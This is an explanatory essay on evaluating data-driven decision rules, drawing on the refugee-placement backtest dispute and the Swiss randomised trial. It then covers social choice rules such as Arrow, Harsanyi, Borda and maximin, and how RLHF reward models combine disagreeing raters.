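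The eight contributions to this average are two 2s and six 0s. Their standard deviation is 0.93, so the standard error is 0.93/√8, or about 0.33. The usual 95% interval, 0.50 ± 0.64, covers every possible employment rate, so eight families are far too few for a useful estimate. With 800 families and the same proportions, the standard error would be about 0.03.

The estimate gets noisier as the number of towns grows. With 43 equally likely towns, the rule's choice matches the recorded placement for about one refugee in 43, and each of those refugees counts 43 times. If 34% find work, the standard error of the estimated employment rate for 1,000 refugees is about 12 percentage points.

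A doubly robust estimate starts from a predictor's forecast m for each family in the town the rule picks, and then corrects it:

estimate = (1/N) × [Σ m over all cases + Σ (Y − m)/p over the cases of agreement]

Suppose m is 0.7 for every family. A model-based estimate would then be 0.70. Among the four cases of agreement, the forecast was 0.3 too low for the two families who found work and 0.7 too high for the two who didn't. The corrections add up to (0.3 + 0.3 − 0.7 − 0.7) / 0.5 = −1.6, which lowers the average by 0.2 and brings the estimate to 0.50, with a standard error of 0.28. The standard error would fall to 0.20 with a predictor that gave half the families 0.8 and half 0.2, if those four forecasts were 0.8 for the two who found work and 0.2 for the two who didn't. When the probabilities are known, a bad predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

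A trial uses the outcome from every market day. The market town could toss a coin each market day to choose between its old stall assignment and the new one. If daily takings have a standard deviation of $300, then after 50 days of each the standard error of the difference is $300 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = $60, which is small enough to detect a true gain of $150 most of the time.

### Why a second model doesn't fix the first

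Model-based estimates are popular because they need no random placement and look precise. They are known to suffer from the optimiser's curse, because the model that chose the actions also scores them. A common safeguard is to score the actions with a second model trained on separate data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves that this safeguard can fail even when both models predict accurately and the past actions were random.

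The first example, restated here for a drug, involves a model that is too simple. Suppose the benefit rises steadily to 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, then drops to zero at the full dose, and that past patients received doses spread evenly over the whole range. A straight line through zero has a typical error of only about 6, but it predicts a benefit of 99.5 at the full dose, so the optimiser picks that dose and patients get no benefit. Fitting a line to a second large batch of data would give practically the same line and so confirm the wrong prediction.

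The second example involves regularisation, which shrinks a model's settings towards zero unless the data strongly support them. Suppose schooling helps refugees find work equally in two towns, but nearly all past refugees went to one of them. The records then contain little evidence on whether schooling matters in both towns or only in the popular one, so the model splits the effect between the two explanations. It therefore understates the disadvantage of having little schooling in the other town, and the optimiser sends people with little schooling there for no real benefit. A second model makes the same split. Enough data would correct this error, but not the one in the first example.

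### The refugee-placement dispute

Refugee placement became the test case for this argument. In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018) fitted a separate model for each location to predict a refugee's chance of finding work there. They combined the predictions for each family into the chance that at least one member would find work. For two adults with chances of 30% and 20%, that is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. An optimiser then chose the placements with the highest average chance, without sending any location more cases than it had actually received.

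| | United States | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Refugees in the data | 33,782 | 22,159 |
| Test group | 919 who arrived in one quarter of 2016 | 888 who arrived in 2013 |
| Outcome | Work after 90 days | Work at the end of the third calendar year |
| Employment, actual placements | 34% | 15% |
| Employment, algorithm's placements | 48% | 26% |
| Relative gain | 41% | 73% |

The 48% and 26% figures were model-based estimates, since nobody had lived under the new placements. The paper said that a randomised trial should ideally test the algorithm.

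In February 2026, Bastani and colleagues challenged this way of measuring gains. They searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. Of the 55 papers they confirmed as fitting this description, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of those evaluated the decision rule with the same model that had produced it. Only nine of the 53 gave a confidence interval for the gain. The survey shows how common the method is in one journal, but not how many of the reported gains are false.

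Bastani and colleagues also built a simulation with 43 locations in which no placement rule could help. Each refugee's chance of work was the sum of one part that depended on the person and another that depended on the place. If two people contribute 30 and 10 percentage points, and two places contribute 20 and 0, the total is 60 whoever goes where. The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, placed 1,000 new ones and repeated the exercise 250 times. The estimated gain under the 2018 method was around 60%. Scoring with models trained on resampled data reduced this false gain for some kinds of model but not for others. Weighting gave estimates that were right on average but too noisy to be useful with so many locations.

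This shows that the method can report a large gain when the true gain is zero. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the real gain may not have been zero, because their simulation leaves out the special fit between person and place that the algorithm is meant to exploit, such as a French speaker's advantage in a French-speaking canton.

Bastani and colleagues had sent their criticism to the 2018 team before publishing it. The reply came in May, when Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, re-estimated the American gains with weighting and doubly robust methods. They used the original models and placements for a year of arrivals, and then newer models for everyone the agency placed in 2016. In some versions they pooled the locations that received under 1% of refugees, to reduce noise. These are four of their ten set-ups,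 with gains in percentage points and 95% intervals in brackets:

| Data | Weighting | Doubly robust | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 13.2 |
| Original, small locations pooled | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 12.5 |
| 2016 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 8.4 |
| 2016, small locations pooled | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 7.8 |

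A third variant replaces each probability with the share of refugees the rule picked for a location who had actually gone there. With all three variants, the ten set-ups yield 30 estimates. All are positive, ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points, but six of the intervals include zero and a seventh starts almost exactly at zero. The estimates are far from independent because they reuse many of the same refugees.

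Bansak and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's curse did not produce the original results, but the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that a true gain of zero looks unlikely. The intervals are too wide to show whether the original estimate of 13.2 points was about right or several points too high, and the doubly robust estimate of 9.6 on the same data would fit either. The intervals also cover only the chance element in past placements, so they don't show whether next year's refugees would gain as much. The method also assumes that those placements were unrelated to anything unrecorded that affects employment, an assumption the team supports with data checks and conversations with the agency.

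Both sides accept weighting as the proper check. Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularisation made their models understate the differences between locations, which made the estimates conservative. In the simulation, models of the same general kind overstated those differences badly. Regularisation can evidently push the estimate either way, and one can't tell which from the model-based estimate alone.

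### The Swiss trial

The trial that the 2018 paper called for ran in Switzerland from January 2020 to June 2023. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 2,000 cases, each a family or a single person. Placement officers saw the canton recommended by the algorithm for half of the cases and one drawn at random, as in normal Swiss practice, for the other half. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew how the recommended canton had been chosen, and the officers followed about 97% of the recommendations.

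Each half had a separate but identical quota of places in every canton. With a shared quota, the algorithm's cases could have taken the best places and left worse ones for the comparison group, and that transfer would have appeared as a gain in the trial's results.

| Outcome | Comparison group | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of months in work over three years | 22.3% | 2.2 (0.05 to 4.33) |
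| The same, cases placed in 2022–2023 | 22.3% | 3.9 (1.11 to 6.68) |
| Any adult in work after 36 months | 47.7% | 5.2 (1.10 to 9.25) |
| Any adult ever in work within three years | 60.9% | 2.3 (−1.61 to 6.13) |

The first row shows the main outcome in the analysis plan, which the team registered before it received any employment data. Its interval only just excludes zero. The figures measure the effect of getting the algorithm's recommendation, which raised the share of cases in the algorithm's preferred canton by 88 percentage points. Some cases in the comparison group were also assigned to that canton by chance. Dividing 2.2 by 0.88 gives the effect of being placed there, 2.5 points.

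The gain came from the later arrivals. Cases placed in 2020 and 2021 showed no detectable benefit, though the model had predicted one. The likely reason is the pandemic, which closed many of the restaurants and hotels where refugees find their first jobs, so patterns in the older data no longer held. The plan listed this risk but did not specify the comparison between early and late cases. The difference between the two groups is borderline, with a p-value of 0.039 or 0.070 depending on the adjustments.

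The 2018 estimate for Switzerland was an employment gain of 11 percentage points in the third year. On the closest comparable measure, the trial found a gain of 4.6 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.5. The optimiser's curse may explain some of the shortfall, but the trial also tested a more restricted rule. The rule had to keep each nationality group spread across the cantons, place cases one at a time without knowing who would arrive next, and work without data on education or job experience. For the 2022–2023 cases, a model-based estimate for this restricted rule was 3.0 points, and the trial found 3.9. A model-based estimate was therefore close to the trial result in normal times but inaccurate when conditions changed.

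A small gain can be worthwhile if it costs little. Bansak and colleagues estimate 0.70 extra months of work per adult, worth about 1,365 Swiss francs to the government, for a running cost of 50 francs, excluding the cost of developing the system.

The trial is much stronger evidence than any of the backtests, but it doesn't settle the American dispute, which concerns another country and employment after 90 days. The people who developed the algorithm also ran the trial. *Policies for Refugee Integration* (Hainmueller, 2026), a review of 181 publications, counts better placement among the policies that the cost evidence supports, but Hainmueller co-led the trial, so the review is not independent support. The review also lists effects on native-born residents as a major gap. The separate quotas stopped the two groups from competing for places, but a refugee who gets a job may still take it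 from somebody else.

### When people can ignore the rule

A trial tests a rule together with the people who apply it. Swiss officers nearly always accepted the recommended canton, partly because they had little information of their own. Recommendations had much less influence on the judges in the Wisconsin court trial and the caseworkers in the older job-programme trial. If a recommendation changes the action in only 5 of every 100 cases, even a 10-point benefit in those cases averages only 0.5 points across all cases. A trial with 1,000 cases in each half would almost certainly fail to detect it.

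A trial can have disappointing results because the rule is bad or because few people followed it. Recording both the recommendation and the action taken helps distinguish these causes.

### A checklist for a claimed gain

1. Did real people experience the outcomes, or did a predictor supply them? A predicted gain is a reason to run a test, even if the predictor is accurate and a second model agrees.
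2. How did past cases get their actions? Weighting needs known probabilities. An organisation can prepare for it by choosing at random between options that look about equally good and recording the odds.
3. For how many cases do the rule and the records agree? A database of 30,000 people may contain only a few hundred useful ones.
4. Does the interval exclude zero, and does it exclude gains too small to pay for the system?
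5. Did the developers fix the rule, the main outcome and the subgroups before they saw the results? If they tried 20 outcomes, one will probably look good by chance.
6. What is the gain in percentage points? Eleven points is a 73% improvement on a base of 15%, but only 24% on a base of 45%.
7. Could the gain be a transfer? If places or jobs are scarce, the test should also count the people who didn't get them.
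8. Did the test include the quotas, arrival order and staff overrides of real use?
9. How old are the training data, and who will notice if the forecasts stop matching the outcomes? In Switzerland, three-year outcomes arrived too late to correct the model during the pandemic, so an earlier measure, such as work after six months, would be a useful warning.

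## Choosing a rule for combining objectives and preferences

So far the town has had one objective, total profit. If it adds a second objective, or considers several people's preferences, it also needs a rule for combining them, and better forecasts won't determine which rule it should use.

### One decision-maker with two goals

Suppose the town cares about takings and about quiet for the people who live around the square. It scores three plans from 0 to 10 on each:

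| Plan | Takings | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Late-night market | 10 | 0 |
| Morning market | 4 | 4 |
| No market | 0 | 10 |

A plan is Pareto efficient if no other plan is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A plan scoring (3, 4) would fail this test, because the morning market has higher takings and is just as quiet. But all three plans in the table pass, so the town needs another rule to choose among them.

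A weighted sum gives takings a weight w and quiet a weight 1 − w. The three plans then score 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so one of the extreme plans always scores 5 or more, and no weighting selects the morning market. If the morning market had scored (6, 6), any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected it. A weighted sum never selects a compromise that lies below the straight line between two other options, whatever the weights.

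Maximin chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are 0, 4 and 0, so it selects the morning market. A hard limit can give the same result. If the town requires a score of at least 3 for quiet and then maximises takings, it chooses the morning market, which scores 4 for takings, over no market, which scores 0. But a minimum of 5 for quiet would leave only the plan with no market, and a minimum of 5 for both goals would rule out every option.

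The weighted sum doesn't select the morning market, and that may be the right result. Holding the late-night market on alternate days would average (5, 5), which is better than the morning market on both goals. The morning market makes sense if the town has to choose one plan permanently, or if a quiet night doesn't make up for a sleepless one.

Maximin also requires the two scales to match. Adding 5 to every quiet score would never change which option has the highest weighted sum, but it would raise the lowest scores to 5, 4 and 0 and change maximin's choice to the late-night market.

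### Several people and no common scale

The two columns could instead be the utilities of two people, Ann and Ben. A town with two goals can decide for itself how much in takings a quiet night is worth, but it is much less clear who could set such an exchange rate between Ann's utility and Ben's.

Doubling all of Ben's utilities leaves his own choices the same, so his choices can't tell us which set of numbers is right. But the totals change from 10, 8 and 10 to 10, 12 and 20, which turns a tie between the extreme plans into a clear win for Ben's favourite. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded the modern theory of collective choice, wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that different rules need different comparisons:

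| Rule | What it has to know |
|---|---|
| Majority voting, Borda rule | Only how each person ranks the options |
| Highest total utility | Whether Ann's gain is larger than Ben's loss |
| Maximin | Whether Ann is worse off than Ben |
| Extra weight for people who are worse off | Both of these, and what counts as zero |

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing utility between people on grounds of common sense, theory and practice. He draws on the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, which could serve as a common unit. Decision-makers would still have to find a way to measure it for everyone affected.

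### Harsanyi's case for adding

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued for adding utilities by starting from choices under risk. His theorem, as Mongin (1994) states it, has two assumptions. Each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, and so does an observer who judges for society. And if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the observer. It follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities plus a constant:

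u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

For example, Ann and Ben each expect 5 from a fair coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), the same as they get from a certain (5, 5). Both are indifferent between the two options, so the observer must be too. Because the observer also uses expected utility, the value of (5, 5) has to be exactly halfway between the values of (10, 0) and (0, 10). The observer therefore can't give (5, 5) extra credit for being equal.

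The theorem doesn't make the weights equal. Some can be negative unless the observer must also prefer one prospect to another whenever everybody does, and even then some people can have a weight of zero. The essay *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes that one could add equal weights as an assumption, but that Harsanyi thought this unnecessary. He asked what a person would choose with an equal chance of being anyone in society, which leads to the average of everyone's utilities. The problem of scale remains, since doubling Ben's utilities and halving his weight gives the same sum.

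Critics have rejected both assumptions. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to using expected utility for the observer. If (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good, expected utility makes a coin toss between them no better than either, although only the toss gives both people a chance of getting 10. Others object to following unanimous preferences under uncertainty. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, in which case their agreement is a poor reason to think the duel is a good idea.

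The "standard objection" to Harsanyi's theorem, as the philosopher John Broome calls it, concerns the meaning of the utility numbers rather than the mathematics. The numbers represent preferences among risky prospects. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains that the theorem may not support utilitarianism at all unless these numbers are connected to well-being.

### Arrow's five conditions

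Arrow's theorem, from *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), shows that with three or more options, no rule that uses only rankings meets all five of the conditions below. The last column gives a rule that breaks only the condition in its row. One of these, the Borda rule, ranks options by how often people prefer them to the other options.

| Condition | In plain words | A rule that breaks only this one |
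|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people submit | Majority voting, used only where preferences are known to fit a pattern that prevents cycles |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, possibly with ties, that never goes round in a circle | Majority voting on each pair of options |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group | A ranking that somebody fixed in advance |
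| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | Borda rule |
| Non-dictatorship | No single person's preferences always prevail | Copying one person's ranking |

Majority voting can go round in a circle even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three councillors rank three options as follows:

| Councillor | First | Second | Third |
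|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. If the council votes on one pair and then puts the winner against the remaining option, the option that enters the vote last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda decides the result. If every ranking is equally likely, cycles become more common with more voters and more options, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

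The theorem assumes that the rule must work for any set of rankings, but many decisions don't require this. Suppose the council is choosing a closing time of 2, 4 or 6 o'clock, and each councillor has a favourite and likes other times less the further they are from it. With an odd number of voters, cycles can't occur, and the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. If the three favourites are 2, 4 and 6, the market closes at 4.

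Of Arrow's conditions, critics most often reject independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) finds it surprising how little has been written to justify the condition. It cites Gerry Mackie's example of the 2000 US presidential election, where independence forbids using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot.

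Others, including Amartya Sen, reject the restriction to rankings. If voters grade each option, ranking the options by their median grade meets all five conditions, restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem hadn't covered this possibility. But the grades have to mean the same thing to everyone, which brings back the problem of comparing preferences between people. Sen proved that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't avoid the impossibility unless those strengths can be compared between people.

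The theorem can also apply to a single decision-maker, with goals in place of voters. A town that prefers whichever plan is better on most of its goals can end up with circular preferences, as the councillors did. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's result doesn't apply to moral values, because a value, unlike a voter, can rank given options in only one way. A rule for weighing values therefore doesn't have to handle every possible set of rankings.

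### One vote, two winners

Suppose 100 residents rank three uses for the square:

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | X | Y | Z |
| 49 | Y | Z | X |

X beats Y by 51 to 49 and beats Z by the same margin. This makes X the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. The Borda rule gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third:

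- X: 51 × 2 = 102
- Y: 51 × 1 + 49 × 2 = 149
- Z: 49 × 1 = 49

Borda therefore picks Y, which nobody ranks last, over X, which 49 people rank last. Both rules use the same head-to-head votes, but majority voting counts how many contests an option wins, while Borda adds up the votes it receives in all of them. Y gets 49 votes against X and 100 against Z, for a total of 149.

The rankings don't show how much anyone cares. Here are three sets of utilities that all fit them, assuming that the numbers are comparable between people:

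| | Utility of X, Y, Z to each of the 51 | Utility of X, Y, Z to each of the 49 | Total for X | Total for Y | Highest total | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 510 | 949 | Y | Y |
| Case 2 | 10, 1, 0 | 8, 10, 9 | 902 | 541 | X | X |
| Case 3 | 10, 3, 0 | 2, 8, 5 | 608 | 545 | X | Y |

Majority voting picks X and Borda picks Y in all three cases. In the first, choosing X would make the 51 slightly better off and the 49 much worse off. In the second, Borda's choice causes the harm.

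### Majority or compromise

With only two options, the case for majority rule is very strong. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that accepts any combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds to every change of vote in the right direction. With more options, the Condorcet winner has the advantage that no majority prefers another option to it. The Center for Effective Government argues that electing the Condorcet winner reflects voters' preferences better in several respects than the most common voting methods.

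The most serious objection is case 1, in which 51 people who barely care outvote 49 who care a great deal. If we could measure each person's stake, weighting votes in proportion to it would maximise total utility. Defenders of equal votes can reply that stakes are hard to check and easy to exaggerate. They can also point out that majority rule gives everyone the best chance of getting their way if stakes are equal and each person is equally likely to favour either option. The second argument fails if the same 49 people lose every vote. To handle cycles, a council can elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise use the Borda rule, as the economist Duncan Black proposed.

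The main argument for Borda is that it finds options with broad support. The mathematician Donald Saari gives another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* illustrates with an example from Condorcet. Among 81 voters, A beats B by 41 to 40, but B has 109 Borda points to A's 101. Thirty voters divide equally among the three rankings of a cycle, and three more form a cycle in the opposite direction. Saari argues that the opinions within each cycle cancel out, which leaves 48 voters, 28 of whom prefer B to A.

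But Borda's choice can depend on an option that has no chance of winning. In the residents' vote, all 100 people prefer Y to Z, yet if Z drops out, X beats Y by 51 to 49. Anyone who can add a weak option to the list may therefore be able to change the winner. Borda's defenders can answer that the 49 who prefer Y to X rank Z between them, which suggests that they see a real gap between the two. But this evidence can be weak. In Case 2, the gap is only 2 points. A better protection is to fix the list of options before anyone knows how people will vote.

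*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes another classic criticism, that the Borda rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. This matters for language models too, because the usual way of training a reward model implicitly ranks answers much as Borda would. Whether blandness is a fault depends on the decision, since it may suit a shared public square but not a prize for new music.

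### Total welfare or the worst off

Maximising total utility takes account of how much people care, so it picks Y in case 1 and X in case 2. The usual objection is that it ignores who gains and who loses. If a plan gives 100 people 1 unit of utility each and takes 90 from another person, the total rises by 10 and the plan goes ahead. Utilitarians can reply that a dollar usually adds more utility for a poor person than for a rich one, so maximising total utility already favours the poor in most decisions about money. This reply doesn't help the person who loses 90, because that loss is already measured in utility.

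The total also depends on how people are compared. One simple method scores each person's favourite option 1 and their least favourite 0. A resident who would hardly notice the difference between the plans then has as much influence as one who would have to move house. Expensive tastes cause a similar difficulty, because the method treats a modest eater with a plain meal as no better off than someone who is satisfied only by caviar.

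Maximin chooses the option in which the worst-off person does best. The philosopher John Rawls defended a principle of this kind, although he applied it to basic goods such as income rather than to utility. His version breaks ties by comparing outcomes for the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Maximin's drawback is that it rejects any gain to other people, however large, to avoid a tiny loss to the worst off. For example, it chooses (4, 4) over (3, 100).

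Prioritarianism avoids this by giving extra weight to gains for people who are worse off without ignoring everyone else. One version adds up the square roots of people's utilities. It scores (10, 0) at 3.2 and (4, 4) at 4, so the equal option ranks higher. But (3, 100) scores 11.7 and ranks above (4, 4), because one person's very large gain outweighs the other's small loss.

When outcomes are uncertain, maximin and the sum of square roots can both overrule a preference that everyone shares, and Harsanyi's theorem explains why. Suppose Ann and Ben can have either a certain (4, 4) or a coin toss that gives (10, 0) or (0, 10). Each expects 5 from the toss and prefers it, but a planner who applies either rule to the final outcomes chooses (4, 4). The planner can answer that Ann and Ben agree only until the coin lands, after which one of them has nothing.

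### What the designer has to settle first

The choice of rule often matters less than whose preferences count. In the residents' vote, three more voters who rank Y first would give Y a majority over X, by 52 to 51. The town has to decide whether to include stallholders who live elsewhere, shoppers from nearby villages and children who will use the square for decades. It should decide this before it can tell whom each answer would favour.

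The list of options needs the same care, and some matters shouldn't be on it. Sen gave the example of a prude, a man he called Lewd and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. If each man decides about his own reading, the group ranks Lewd reading the book above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above the prude reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to Lewd reading it, Lewd because he enjoys the thought and the prude because he wants to keep the book from Lewd, so the group's preferences form a cycle. Sen concluded that individual rights can conflict with unanimous preferences, so a designer has to decide which takes priority.

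Finally, the designer has to decide whether to measure strength of preference. Rankings are easier to collect, but they can't distinguish case 1 from case 2. If the rule uses utilities, somebody has to compare one person's gain with another's loss. The decision analyst Keeney, who derived a group utility function from conditions similar to Arrow's, made this comparison an explicit step and suggested who might carry it out. A town could have an elected council set the weights and publish them. If nobody is willing to defend the weights in public, the town should use a rule that needs only rankings.

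## How training on human feedback combines raters who disagree

When developers train a language model on many people's judgements, they choose a rule for combining those judgements. The rule follows from the training formula, which few people think of as a voting system. Halpern and colleagues point out that the usual method treats conflicting judgements as noisy readings of one shared opinion.

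### From comparisons to a trained model

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot user struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose 100 raters compare a secular answer, A, with a religious answer, B, and 60 choose A.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater chooses A over B depends only on the difference between the scores:

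P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance. Each comparison adds a loss of

log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

and training looks for the scores with the lowest total. With 60 votes against 40, the average loss is 0.693 if the scores are equal and 0.713 if A leads by 1. It is lowest, at 0.673, when A leads by log(60/40) = 0.41, the lead that reproduces the 60% vote.

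In the second step, developers train the language model to maximise

average score − β × KL divergence from the base model

The base model is the language model before this step, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its base probability times e^(r/β). If the base model produces A and B equally often, the trained model produces A 60% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.1. A weak penalty can therefore make the model's answers almost uniform when only a modest majority of raters agree, and it also makes over-optimisation more likely.

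*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model, gives the same result as RLHF in the paper's setting.

### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give every answer any score. For one prompt, let D be the distribution from which the compared answers come, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z. An answer's Borda score is its average vote share against a random opponent:

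Borda(y) = E[P(y ≻ z)], with z drawn from D

If r(y) rises slightly, the expected loss changes at the rate

D(y) × E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

At the lowest loss this rate is zero for every answer, so

Borda(y) = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))]

The right-hand side increases with r(y), and the opponents are the same for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher r, which proves that the reward model ranks answers by the Borda rule. The proof assumes that the best scores are finite. Ernst Zermelo published the last equation in 1929 in work on tournament results. In the residents' vote of 51 against 49, a reward model would score Y highest, as the Borda rule did.

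Many developers first reduce the labels for each pair to the majority view. A 60–40 split then becomes a win for A, and the fitted scores follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the residents' vote, X would now come first with two wins. However, a 51–49 vote counts as much as a unanimous one. With only A and B to compare, A would always win in the data, so the loss would put no limit on A's lead, and the 40 people who chose B would have no influence.

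### Near-copies can change the winner

An answer's Borda score depends on its opponents, and language models tend to produce many versions of the same few answers. Suppose A still beats B by 60 to 40, and the developer adds B′, a slightly clumsier version of B that every rater places just below B. The Borda totals are:

- A: 60 × 2 = 120
- B: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140
- B′: 40 × 1 = 40

B now wins, although no rater has changed their preference between A and B. In the fitted reward model, A's reward goes from 0.41 above B's to 0.31 below it. Majority labels would still put A first, because a majority prefers A in both of its comparisons.

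Copies can also change the winner when raters have no preference between them. Suppose A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 75 to 25. A wins with 120 points to B's 115. Adding a copy of C gives A another 60 points and B another 75, so B wins by 190 to 180.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang. The remedy weights each answer based on how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate, then multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both answers. C and its copy then share the weight that C had alone, which restores the original scores and returns A to first place.

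Their guarantee assumes that vote shares change gradually as answers become more alike, so raters should split almost evenly between near-copies. The example with B′ breaks this assumption because all 100 raters prefer B to B′. If B and B′ shared B's weight, B would still lead A by about 0.1. Someone also has to define which answers count as close.

### When the reward model can't fit everyone

A real reward model calculates scores from a limited number of parameters, which lets it score new answers but prevents it from setting every answer's score independently. In 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues proved that this limit can make a reward model contradict a unanimous vote. In their framework, linear social choice, each answer has a list of features, and its score is a weighted sum of those features.

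Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* with a case like this one. A single rater values answers at 0.5 × detail + 1 × tact. The reward model also uses a weighted sum, but the squares of its two weights must add up to 1.

| Answer | Detail | Tact | Value to the rater | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
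| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

Training puts a weight of almost 1 on detail and about 0.06 on tact. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in detail, so fitting those reduces the loss most. The third answer scores below the second, although the only rater prefers the third. With several raters, the weights need no explicit limit, because large score differences lead to a high loss wherever raters disagree.

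Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can still occur with richer reward models, whose scores are polynomials of any fixed degree or come from small neural networks. They also prove that linear rewards respect unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and all the differences have the same size. Even then, the reward model can contradict a majority. The counterexamples are constructed, so they don't show how often large reward models fail in this way.

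Thousands of raters rarely all agree, but unanimity matters more when developers train on a few written principles and treat each one as a voter. An answer that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another could still get the lower score.

A separate difficulty arises when majority preferences form a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three answers where each beats the next, and the last beats the first, by two votes to one. To match the votes, each answer's reward score must be log 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than that of the answer it beats. These differences add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle must add up to zero, so no single set of scores can match all three votes.

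A reward model that makes finer distinctions between answers fits some comparisons better, but it also exposes more of these circular preferences. On data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues found that total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which answer a rater chose, but not how much the choice mattered to the rater. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a rater chooses y over z with probability σ(η × (u(y) − u(z))). A larger η means more consistent choices.

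Let η be 5. Suppose 20 raters value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while 80 raters value that answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first answer wins about half of its comparisons, because the 20 choose it almost every time and the 80 reject it only 62% of the time. The other answers also win about half of theirs. The votes look the same as if every rater were indifferent, but the first answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08. If there are many answers and each rater makes one comparison, no method can identify the best answer except by luck, so it will usually choose one with 2.5 times lower average utility.

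The general lower limit on distortion is

η / (4σ(η) − 2)

This lower limit is 1.08 for η = 1, 2.5 for η = 5 and 10 for η = 20, and is about η/2 for large η. Noisy choices help because a rater with a weak preference changes sides more often than one with a strong preference. The Borda rule, and therefore RLHF without a KL penalty, has a distortion of at least about η. Gölz and colleagues prove that this distortion is at most the square of the lower limit, which is 6.4 for η = 5.

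A KL limit can make the loss much worse. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular answer that the base model rarely produces. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but may score two other answers wrongly if raters seldom compare them directly. The KL limit keeps the popular answer rare, so the trained model has to choose between the other two using those scores. Gölz and colleagues show that distortion can then grow exponentially with η. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, distortion has no upper limit.

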